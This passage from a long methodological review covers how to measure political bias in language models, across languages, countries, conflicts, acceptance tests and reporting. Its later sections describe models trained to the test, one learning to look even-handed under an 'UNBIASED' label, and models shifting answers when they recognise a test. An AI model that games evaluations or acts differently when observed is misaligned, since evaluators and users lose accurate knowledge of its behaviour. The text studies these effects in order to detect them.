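| Llama 3.3 70B | −27.8 | −10.6 | +3.1 | +8.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | −18.0 | +23.2 | −5.5 | −13.6 |
| Qwen-3 | −14.3 | +28.2 | −5.8 | −16.1 |

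On issues about China, every model was 17 to 43 points more favourable in Chinese than in English. On issues about the US, Chinese prompts made the Chinese models more negative but the American models slightly more positive. Lim and Röttger conclude that English prompts favour the US, but the totals for the American models don't show this. The totals are also hard to interpret because the US set includes subjects such as closer ties between China and Russia in opposition to the US, and a text that favours those ties isn't pro-American.

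Changing the language had an average effect of 0.066, and changing the model's country of origin had an average effect of 0.056, measured by the Jensen–Shannon divergence as in IssueBench. Both are about as large as the gap between a model that supports a policy in 65% of its texts and one that supports it in 35%. Language mattered only slightly more than origin overall. It mattered more on most Chinese issues, such as Xi Jinping's approach to governing, and less on most American ones. With only two models from each country, an apparent origin effect could also reflect differences between these particular companies.

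### Sixteen languages and one country with four

*Clash of Languages* covered many more combinations, with 11 models and 16 languages. For each model, language and topic, the researchers fitted a formula to distinguish ten passages supporting one side from ten opposing it. They then used the formula to score ten neutral passages between −1 (against) and +1 (for). If a model's neutral texts on immigration average +0.3 in Spanish and −0.2 in Thai, the Spanish texts are more like its favourable texts and the Thai texts are more like its critical ones.

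Language explains about 7.5% of all the variation, roughly five times as much as the choice of model, which explains about 1.4%. Both effects belong to the systematic part of the variation, which is 12% of the total. The other 88% comes from differences between prompts on the same topic in the same language. Most of the language effect changes from topic to topic, so a fixed correction for Thai or Spanish would not work.

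Part of the language effect may come from the translation. Claude Opus 4.7 translated the phrases in the prompts, and all the models received the same translations. Amayuelas and colleagues estimated how much a different translation could matter by swapping near-synonyms such as "about" and "regarding". The swaps moved the neutral texts by 0.16 points, compared with 0.28 for changing the language and 0.09 for changing the model. Wording could therefore account for much of the language effect, though probably not all of it.

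Language had a much larger effect than the choice of model here, but not in the US–China experiment, perhaps because the subjects differed. Few companies have a national interest in public transport or school reform, whereas sovereignty over Taiwan matters a great deal in China. This method also compares each model's neutral texts with its own arguments, so if its neutral texts and its arguments on both sides were all too friendly to a government, the score wouldn't show it.

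The paired requests in the same study showed a different pattern. Between 60% and 75% of pairs were even-handed on gender, immigration and climate change, compared with more than 82% on each of the other 11 topics. All 11 models did worst on those three topics. Switching to another model would change the overall level of even-handedness but not the topics on which users get unequal help.

Switzerland allows a cleaner test of how language affects a model's answers, because the government publishes the same referendum information in German, French, Italian and Romansh. The country, the proposal and the parties stay fixed, and the comparison doesn't depend on a researcher's translation. Barmettler found that GPT-5.4 was 98% consistent across the four languages and a Mistral model only 50%. Some of that inconsistency may come from weak language skills rather than politics, since Romansh has only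 about 60,000 regular speakers and models have been trained on little of it.

### The country an issue belongs to

The country an issue comes from can affect the political bias a model shows, even when the language stays the same. In *Polar*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested this with 1,004 American and 1,009 South Korean items, each in both English and Korean. They took the positions mainly from the Manifesto Project, a database of statements from party programmes that researchers have coded by subject and direction.

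Each item has a neutral opening and three possible endings. For example, "A modern framework for labor should be designed to" can be followed by support for stronger union rights, support for looser labour laws, or an irrelevant phrase about organising handwritten labels. The test calculates the probability the model assigns to each ending. The irrelevant ending exposes models that look balanced only because they can't interpret the text. Sampling and refusals don't affect the result, but the test doesn't measure responses a user would read.

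With each item in both languages, researchers can separate the effect of country from that of language. The figures in this table are invented and show how often a model prefers the left-wing or progressive ending.

| | In English | In Korean |
|---|---|---|
| American issues | 68% | 62% |
| Korean issues | 55% | 51% |

The averages are 65% for American issues and 53% for Korean ones, a difference of 12 points. They are 61.5% in English and 56.5% in Korean, a difference of five points.

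All 38 models tested leaned left and progressive on American issues but were more centred and mixed on Korean ones. Translation alone also shifted the scores. The same model can therefore look left-wing or moderate depending on which country's standards are applied. However, the comparison between countries uses different sentences, and one side's endings could be more probable because they contain more familiar phrases.

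Other Korean results are less moderate. In *Diagnosing Korean-Language LLM Political Bias via Census-Grounded Agent Simulation* (2026), models played South Korean voters, and the simulated moderates chose progressive candidates 97% of the time. *한국어 언어모델의 정치편향성 측정* ("Measuring the political bias of Korean language models") gave three local questionnaires to seven Korean models. Most leaned moderately left on the economy, but they differed widely on social questions. These results don't contradict the more centred ones from Polar, because playing a voter, answering a questionnaire and ranking sentence endings are different tasks. But they show that one test isn't enough to call a model centrist in Korea.

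### Bias between countries in conflict

International conflicts need a different reference point because the sides are countries rather than parties. *Poli-Bias* describes an invented violation of international law, such as an attack on civilians, and swaps the names of the attacker and the victim. Seven open models classified the act, rated its severity and defended each side, which produced 5,600 pairs of answers. The grader scored five kinds of difference, including loaded language and the assignment of blame, from 0 to 3 each, so a very uneven pair could score up to 15.

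Any two long answers differ somewhat, so the researchers also used fictional countries and calm pairs such as France and Germany as controls. Every model was less even-handed about countries in conflict or tension than about the controls, with gaps between 0.50 points for Gemma 4 31B and 2.11 for Qwen3.5 122B. The researchers then measured how much answers changed when they reworded only the opening sentence. Swapping the country names added 1.24 points to that change for rival countries and 0.57 for the controls, so nearly half of the effect of swapping names has nothing to do with conflict.

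Some of the unevenness arose because models rejected the scenario for one country but accepted it for the other. Qwen3.5 122B did this in 22.3% of the pairs involving rivals. Both Qwen models were also much less even-handed when China was involved, by 1.63 and 2.43 points, while no other model's gap exceeded 0.55 points. Those other models included MiniMax M2.7, which is also Chinese, so coming from China is not enough to produce this bias.

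*Poli-Bias* used only English, which may hide further differences. Chupilkin (2026), in *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models*, gave three models the same statements in 112 languages. The balance between answers leaning towards Russia and those leaning towards Ukraine varied by language, and the pattern was similar in all three models.

### Building a measure for a new country

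The issues should come from local voting advice tools, party programmes or recent parliamentary debates, including subjects that would mean little elsewhere, such as Sweden's state monopoly on alcohol sales. Each proposal needs two opposite wordings, for example "introduce a wealth tax" and "keep wealth untaxed", so that a model's tendency to agree cancels out. The questions should also be open, so "Write about whether Sweden should adopt the euro" is better than "Write about why Sweden should adopt the euro".

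The designer can represent the parties by their answers to the same questionnaire or by their votes on motions from after the models were trained. Someone who knows the country's politics needs to check the votes and remove those decided by coalition deals. The published distances should include rows for two imaginary models, one that is always neutral and one that always agrees. A real model is noticeably close to a party only if it is closer to that party than both of them are.

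Native speakers should write the prompts, starting from what local users ask chatbots. Comparing languages also requires matching prompts, so two translators should each translate the originals independently. If the two Swedish versions give scores of +0.10 and +0.30 and the English original gives +0.25, the difference between languages is no larger than the difference between translators, and the designer shouldn't report a language effect.

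The designer should check the grader separately in every language. Lim and Röttger had people label 250 English and 250 Chinese texts, and their grader's macro F1 was 0.81 in English and 0.80 in Chinese. But a grader can be equally accurate in two languages and still create a false gap between them. If it misclassifies 10% of balanced texts as favourable in English and 10% as critical in Chinese, the false gap on balanced texts is 20 points. The designer should therefore count the errors in each direction separately, using labels from people who support different local parties.

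With 50 issues, two wordings of each issue and 100 requests per wording, testing in one language requires 10,000 texts per model. Adding a second language with two translations of each wording brings the total to 30,000.

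## Testing whether the new measure is reliable and valid

Once a designer has chosen issues, requests, a grader and reference points, the measure will produce a score for any model. A 62-item quiz also produces a score, so the new measure has to pass some tests before anyone relies on it. The five acceptance tests here start with the one that takes the least work, and a measure that fails an early test isn't worth taking further. The designer should write down the pass marks before running the tests, because almost any result is easy to explain away afterwards.

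### Stability across paraphrases and repeats

To test whether the measure is reliable, the designer splits the templates at random into two halves and scores the same models with each half. If the two halves give different scores, the designer can rerun one half on another day and have the grader score the same answers twice, to see whether the gap comes from the wording, the model's randomness or the grader. The measure fails if a model's scores on the two halves often differ by as much as the scores of the models the designer wants to tell apart.

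The paraphrases must be politically neutral. "Estate tax" and "death tax" name the same tax, but its opponents prefer the second term. If a model's answers become more hostile to the tax when the prompt says "death tax", the model is responding to a political signal, much as it might respond to a user's party label. That shift is a finding about the model, so it shouldn't count against the measure. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) tests such word swaps separately from questions with built-in political assumptions, since a new assumption also changes the question's meaning.

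Agreement statistics can make answers seem more stable than they are. Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, gave 43 models 92 policy questions from a large US voter survey and then reworded the instruction. Among the 33 models that usually took a position, kappa between the original and reworded versions averaged about 0.7, and they call the positions essentially invariant. If answers split evenly between "support" and "oppose", a kappa of 0.7 means that about 14 of the 92 answers changed. That is probably acceptable for an overall average, but not for a claim about a single issue.

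### How many issues, templates and samples

The designer also needs to know how precise the score is. In this invented example, a model's score runs from −1 (left) to +1 (right), and the test has 40 issues, 25 templates and five samples of each request. A pilot study has split the variance into four parts, as in the variance formula for questionnaires. Dividing each part by the number of separate draws it is averaged over gives its contribution to the score's error variance.

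| Source of variation | Variance | Divided by | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issue | 0.20 | 40 | 0.00500 |
| Template | 0.02 | 25 | 0.00080 |
| Interaction (a template matters more on some issues) | 0.10 | 40 × 25 | 0.00010 |
| Residual (repeats of the same request) | 0.30 | 40 × 25 × 5 | 0.00006 |

The contributions add up to 0.00596, and the square root of that is the standard error, about 0.077. Most of it comes from the issues, so extra samples are almost useless:

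| Design | Answers | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 40 issues, 25 templates, 5 samples | 5,000 | 0.077 |
| Twice the samples | 10,000 | 0.077 |
| Twice the templates | 10,000 | 0.074 |
| Twice the issues | 10,000 | 0.058 |
| 200 issues, 25 templates, 1 sample | 5,000 | 0.043 |

The 95% margin of error is about twice the standard error, or ±0.15 for the original design, so a score of −0.12 would not show a left lean across political issues in general. With 80 issues, the margin is ±0.11, and the same score would be barely large enough to show a left lean. Treating the 5,000 answers as independent would give a standard error of 0.011, about seven times too small, so almost any score would look significant.

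The issue term applies only to claims that go beyond the issues tested. For a statement about these 40 issues alone, the standard error is about 0.031. When comparing two models, the designer should subtract their scores issue by issue and calculate the standard error from the differences, because some issues shift every model's score in the same direction. The pilot also needs a fair number of issues, because with only ten, the true issue variance could be anywhere from half to three times the estimate.

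### Neutral fine-tuning

The earlier fine-tuning experiments did not establish whether the results came from a flaw in the quiz or a real change in the models. The same experiments should be repeated with the new measure, using several training seeds.

Because the new measure already scores written answers, it needs an outside check. The designer can show readers two answers to the same ordinary request, one from before the training and one from after, and ask which is further left. With 400 comparisons, the margin of error is about five percentage points. If the score shifts but readers pick each version as further left about half the time, the measure fails the check and is probably responding to something like length or tone. If readers see the same shift, the model has changed and the measure has detected the change.

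### Models made partisan on purpose

A measure that always gave the same score would pass the first two tests, so the third checks that the score changes when a model has a known slant. Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) provide an example in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, using Anthropic's paired requests. They wrote 3,240 new pairs in the same categories and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer them in four editorial voices, from strongly progressive to strongly conservative. They then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on the answers, with five seeds, and tested it on Anthropic's own 1,350 pairs. Claude Haiku 4.5 graded the responses and judged 82.0% of the original model's pairs even-handed, compared with 49.8% of the fine-tuned model's.

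Slanted training evidently changes scores on the paired test. But Harris and colleagues did not train a version on balanced articles, so some of the 32-point fall may come from fine-tuning itself. A full check needs a left-slanted, a right-slanted and a balanced version, all trained on texts of the same type and length.

Telling a model to play a partisan is easier, but it may not comply. Debevc and colleagues instructed models to answer as authoritarian left-wingers. Leaving out the smallest model, 74% of the economic answers pointed left as instructed, but only 48% of the social answers pointed in the authoritarian direction. One model, for example, rejected "an eye for an eye" in favour of rehabilitation. Someone who saw only the scores might conclude that the test can't detect authoritarian views, when the models often hadn't expressed any. Researchers should therefore confirm that the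 control texts are partisan before blaming the measure for failing to detect partisanship.

A change in a model's tendency to agree can also look like a change in its politics. *Political Plasticity* (2026) prompted models to lean left or right, compared how often they answered "yes", and repeated the comparison with questions about conservatism instead of freedom. If the prompts changed the models' politics, the gap between the left- and right-prompted models should reverse in the second comparison. If it doesn't, one of the prompts may just make models answer "yes" more often.

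Commercial chatbots with a political brand make poor controls because their answers may not match the marketing. Brookings found that the chatbots from conservative social networks performed unevenly.

Without training anything, the designer can also find the smallest slant the measure detects. Suppose 1,000 neutral answers average 0, and the designer replaces 100 of them with answers that people from both sides have judged fully right-wing (+1). The score should rise by 0.10. If it rises by only 0.04, the grader is missing more than half of the slant. Repeating the test with left-wing answers shows whether the measure is equally sensitive in both directions.

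### Agreement with other measures

The new measure should broadly agree with existing measures that use different methods, since similar methods can share the same errors. *The Model as One Rater Among Several* (2026), which used a panel of language models to rate political positions, warns that nine agreeing models "amount to nine correlated readings".

Even measures from the same team can give conflicting results. Aldahoul and colleagues had language models vote on bills as members of Congress, rule on cases as Supreme Court justices and answer survey questions as voters. Most models looked moderate compared with the legislators and justices, but all were on the Democratic side compared with voters. The models' ranking also depended on the scale. GLM 5 Turbo was among the most conservative on the congressional scale but among the most liberal on the voter scale, and Phi 3.5 MoE showed the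 reverse pattern. If a designer validated a new measure against only one of these scales, the choice of scale could reverse the conclusion about either model.

A correlation between two measures also depends on which models the designer includes. The eight models in Barmettler's Swiss comparison gave a correlation of −0.25, with a plausible range from about −0.81 to +0.55. The models were also very similar. By his measure, leading models agreed with one another on 92.3% of the questionnaire, compared with 88.6% for politicians from the same party. When models hardly differ, small errors change their order, and even two good measures can correlate weakly.

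It takes about 20 models to detect a true correlation of 0.6 four times out of five, and adding the deliberately partisan versions widens the range of scores. The new measure fails if it correlates with no measure that uses a different method, or if it correlates more strongly with answer length or refusals than with those measures.

### The Washington Post test

A Washington Post test from June 2026 shows how two reasonable measures can give different results for the same model. In *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, Schaul (2026) asked six models the political questions from the slant study by Westwood, Grimmer and Hall. The Post reached the models through their APIs, told them to write no more than 30 words at a ninth-grade reading level, and sorted the answers by hand according to whether they contained left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both. It also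 asked every question five times and had another model sort those answers. That model's labels matched the reporter's 98% of the time.

GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers and only right-leaning arguments in one. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave arguments from both sides in over 90% of its answers. The left-only share was 70% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 50% for Gab's Arya, 43% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 40% for Grok 4.3, according to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*. With about 30 questions, the 95% confidence interval for GPT-5.5's 80% is roughly 63% to 90%, and Claude and Grok differ by a single question.

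Thirty words are enough for two short sentences. A model can fit in both sides, as Gemini usually did, but little else. The limit therefore shows what a model includes first when space is short, and it can make a model look one-sided even if it would present the other side in a third sentence. Anthropic objected that the test does not reflect how most people use its products and that Claude normally has more room for context.

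*Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*, a post on the forum LessWrong, repeated the test and removed its restrictions step by step. The table shows the share of answers with only left-leaning arguments.

| Version of the test | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| The Post's published result | 80% | 43% |
| Repeat with the same instructions | About 80% | 38% |
| No word limit | 62% | 17% |
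| No system prompt at all | 34% | 9% |
| No system prompt, fringe questions removed | 16% | 0% |

For GPT-5.5, removing the word limit lowered the share by about 18 points, and removing the other instructions lowered it by another 28, although the post calls the word limit the dominant influence. The other instructions included "Do not give the essay a title", and the word "essay" may have encouraged the model to argue for one side. However, the effect of each sentence on its own was within the margin of error.

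The last row includes only questions where at least 30% of Democrats favour the left-leaning answer and at least 30% of Republicans favour the right-leaning one. This filter removes about a third of the questions, including one on whether the US should conquer territory for resources. Few Republicans support that, so rejecting it is poor evidence of a left lean.

However, an answer can mention both sides and still lean towards one. When two newer models regraded the last set of answers for overall leaning, they rated 67% of GPT-5.5's answers as at least slightly left of centre, though only 10.5% as solidly left. They rated 81% of Claude's as even-handed. So the direction of the Post's result holds for GPT-5.5, but the 80% figure depends heavily on the format. The Post's ranking of Gemini, Claude and GPT by how often they gave both sides also matches the order in the previous month's NewsBench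 test, which used a slightly older Claude.

Company tests can find less bias than the Post's test for several reasons. They allow answers of normal length. OpenAI exempts subjects with only one legitimate viewpoint, which could excuse a one-sided answer about conquest. Its score also reflects how serious the bias is, while the Post counts mild and extreme one-sided answers alike. Anthropic's paired requests mostly test how models help users support a chosen side, while the Post's questions didn't ask models to support one. OpenAI and Google told the Post that they could not reproduce its results. The LessWrong replication reproduced the results for GPT-5.5 using the published instructions, so OpenAI may have used different settings.

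### Predicting behaviour in other tasks

If a score reflects a general political lean, it should predict what a model does in tasks that aren't political tests. Debevc and colleagues took a first step toward checking this by assigning models political roles and giving them two practical tasks.

In one test, the models judged whether 13,320 texts contained hate speech against one of ten groups. Assigning the models a political role shifted the average probability of a "hate" verdict by at most 0.13, although the same roles could move a Political Compass score by several points. The targeted group mattered more. With no role assigned, the models ranked a hateful text above a harmless one 69% of the time when the target was LGBTQ+ people but only 57% when it was women, compared with 50% for guessing.

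In the other task, the models judged whether 30 debate topics expressed a positive or negative sentiment towards their subject. Accuracy fell by 11.7 percentage points in libertarian roles, 11.1 in right-wing ones, 9.9 in left-wing ones and 9.3 in authoritarian ones, but by only 2.6 in a centrist role. The similar falls on the left and right suggest that playing a strong political role makes the models less accurate, whatever the role's political direction.

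Neither result shows that a political score predicts behaviour, because Debevc and colleagues have not yet compared the models' ordinary scores with their errors. A proper test would predict the direction of the errors in advance. For example, models could rate equally hostile remarks about Democrats and Republicans, or choose five of ten arguments to keep in a summary of a debate. Models with more left-wing scores should judge the remarks about Democrats more harshly and keep more left-wing arguments. The measure fails if its scores predict these choices no better than the models' size does.

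### Whether slanted answers change readers' views

Political bias in language models is a concern largely because it may influence users. Aldahoul and colleagues tested this in a preregistered experiment (they published their analysis plan beforehand). Voters who discussed a policy issue with a model moved an average of 3.5 percentage points towards that model's measured position.

That average combines two very different results. When the researchers told a model to argue for one side, opinions shifted by over ten points more than in ordinary conversations. When the model behaved normally, they detected no effect, and the result was precise enough to rule out even the smallest effect they had decided in advance to count as meaningful. Voters who followed the news closely were as easy to persuade as those who didn't.

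So a model's measured position did not predict its influence in ordinary use. The normal conversations may have contained little slant, or they may have been slanted but failed to persuade users. Grading them with the new measure would help distinguish these explanations. One conversation about one issue also can't show the effect of months of use.

Publishing a score that wrongly labels a model partisan could make people less willing to accept accurate information from it. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) measured how well models talked people out of misconceptions. On a scale from 0 to 4, agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points when people had no information about bias, by 0.93 after a light warning that the model was politically biased, and by 0.86 after a heavy one. The heavy warning reduced the correction by 28%.

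### Change over time

A score describes a model on the date it was tested. In *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) put over 12,000 questions to 12 models almost daily from July to November 2024. They collected 16 million responses (Kulp, 2025, *MIT researchers studied 16 million election-related AI responses*).

The questions were of three kinds. Some should have had stable answers, such as those about a candidate's record before 2024. Others had answers that could change with the news, and 32 had nothing to do with the election. Cen and colleagues converted each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning and measured how far it was from the average of that model's answers to the same question.

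The answers of models without web access changed abruptly on 3 September, 24 September and 2 October, although these models could not have read the news. The October change matched an update to GPT-4o, but Cen and colleagues could not explain the other two. On 3 September, several Claude and GPT models changed together, including a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that the team had pinned by date. Anthropic and OpenAI are unlikely to have changed their models on the same day. The team also switched to a different Perplexity model that day, so a change in the team's own software seems at least as likely an explanation.

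The jumps may not have been political either. For example, after 3 September, Claude's refusals to forecast the vote more often began with "I apologize". Answers also varied from day to day, even at temperature zero, so each round of a repeated test needs several samples.

Two controls help to show why a score changed between rounds. The designer can test a downloaded open model, whose internal numbers stay fixed, in every round. If its score moves, the test software or the grader has changed. The designer can also rescore some old answers with the current grader. If those scores move, the grader has changed. The 2024 study cost about $33,500, not counting free credits from OpenAI and Google. Chara Podimata, one of the researchers, told Kulp that such studies should become a regular part of every US election.

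### Training to the test

Once a measure matters to companies, they may train their models to do well on it. This is harmless if the models also improve elsewhere. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) defines two measures of how consistently a model responds to matched requests, such as ones about Obama and Reagan. It then trains a model to be consistent and reports the model's results on the same two measures. Researchers need a test with a different design to confirm such a gain.

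The experiment by Harris and colleagues shows how much such a score can depend on a few words. In a second version of their training, each request had a label describing the editorial voice of the answer. They then tested the model with a label it had not seen in training, "UNBIASED". The share of even-handed pairs was 64.8%, compared with 49.8% for the model trained without labels and 49.4% for one trained with shuffled labels.

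The training answers were as slanted as before, but the model had learned to connect the slant with the label, so it could be fairly even-handed under one label and slanted under another. Harris and colleagues intended this to limit the damage from bad training data, but it only partly did, since the original model scored 82.0%. A model could in principle also learn to change its slant when a request is worded like a typical test. The training requests came from the same categories as the test, so the experiment can't show whether the improvement extends to other political conversations. The grader and the model that wrote the training answers were both versions of Claude, which may also have affected the scores.

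### Hidden items and models that recognise a test

To detect training to the test, a designer can write all the items together, publish a random part and keep the rest private. Suppose a model is even-handed on 95% of 1,350 public pairs and 88% of 300 private ones. The seven-point gap has a margin of error of about four points, so chance probably doesn't explain it. A difference in difficulty probably doesn't either, because the split was random. A company can record the requests sent to its models, so the designer should replace some of the private items after each round. The designer should also have outside reviewers check the private items for slanted wording.

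When the items come from public events, their dates offer a similar check. Barmettler tested for memorised results by comparing referenda held before and after each model's release. Command A matched the public's vote in 80% of the earlier referenda and 75% of the later ones, while Llama 4 Maverick matched it in 75% and 62.5%. Neither drop was statistically significant, but each model had only eight later referenda, so a single one changes the share by 12.5 points.

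A model may also behave differently because it recognises a test, even if it has never seen the items. When Debevc and colleagues reminded models that they were completing a political test, most scores moved slightly towards the centre. Researchers can check for this effect by sending the same request alone and in the middle of an ordinary conversation, such as one about planning a school debate. They can also ask a separate copy of the model how likely each request is to be a test. If the model's answers lean clearly more to one side when requests don't look like tests, the published score understates the lean that users see. A longer conversation can also change answers for other reasons, so researchers should put non-political requests through the same procedure.

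### What to report

A published score should come with enough detail for someone else to repeat the test and disagree with it:

- the definition of bias, the opposing sides, the country, the language and the dates of testing
- the exact model and product, with the system prompt, memory, web search and sampling settings
- every public issue and template, where they came from, and how many items remain hidden
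- the number of issues, templates and samples, and a standard error that includes variation between issues
- results for each issue and each type of asker, with refusals and unusable answers counted separately
- the grader's name, version and instructions, and its error rates for left-leaning and right-leaning answers
- the scores that an always-neutral model and an always-agreeing model would get
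- who the human judges were, how they divided into sides and how often they agreed
- the result of each acceptance test, including any that the measure failed or the designer skipped
- the gap between public and hidden items, and whether any developer saw the items or trained on similar ones
- who paid for the work, and any ties to the companies tested
- the raw answers, apart from those to hidden items.
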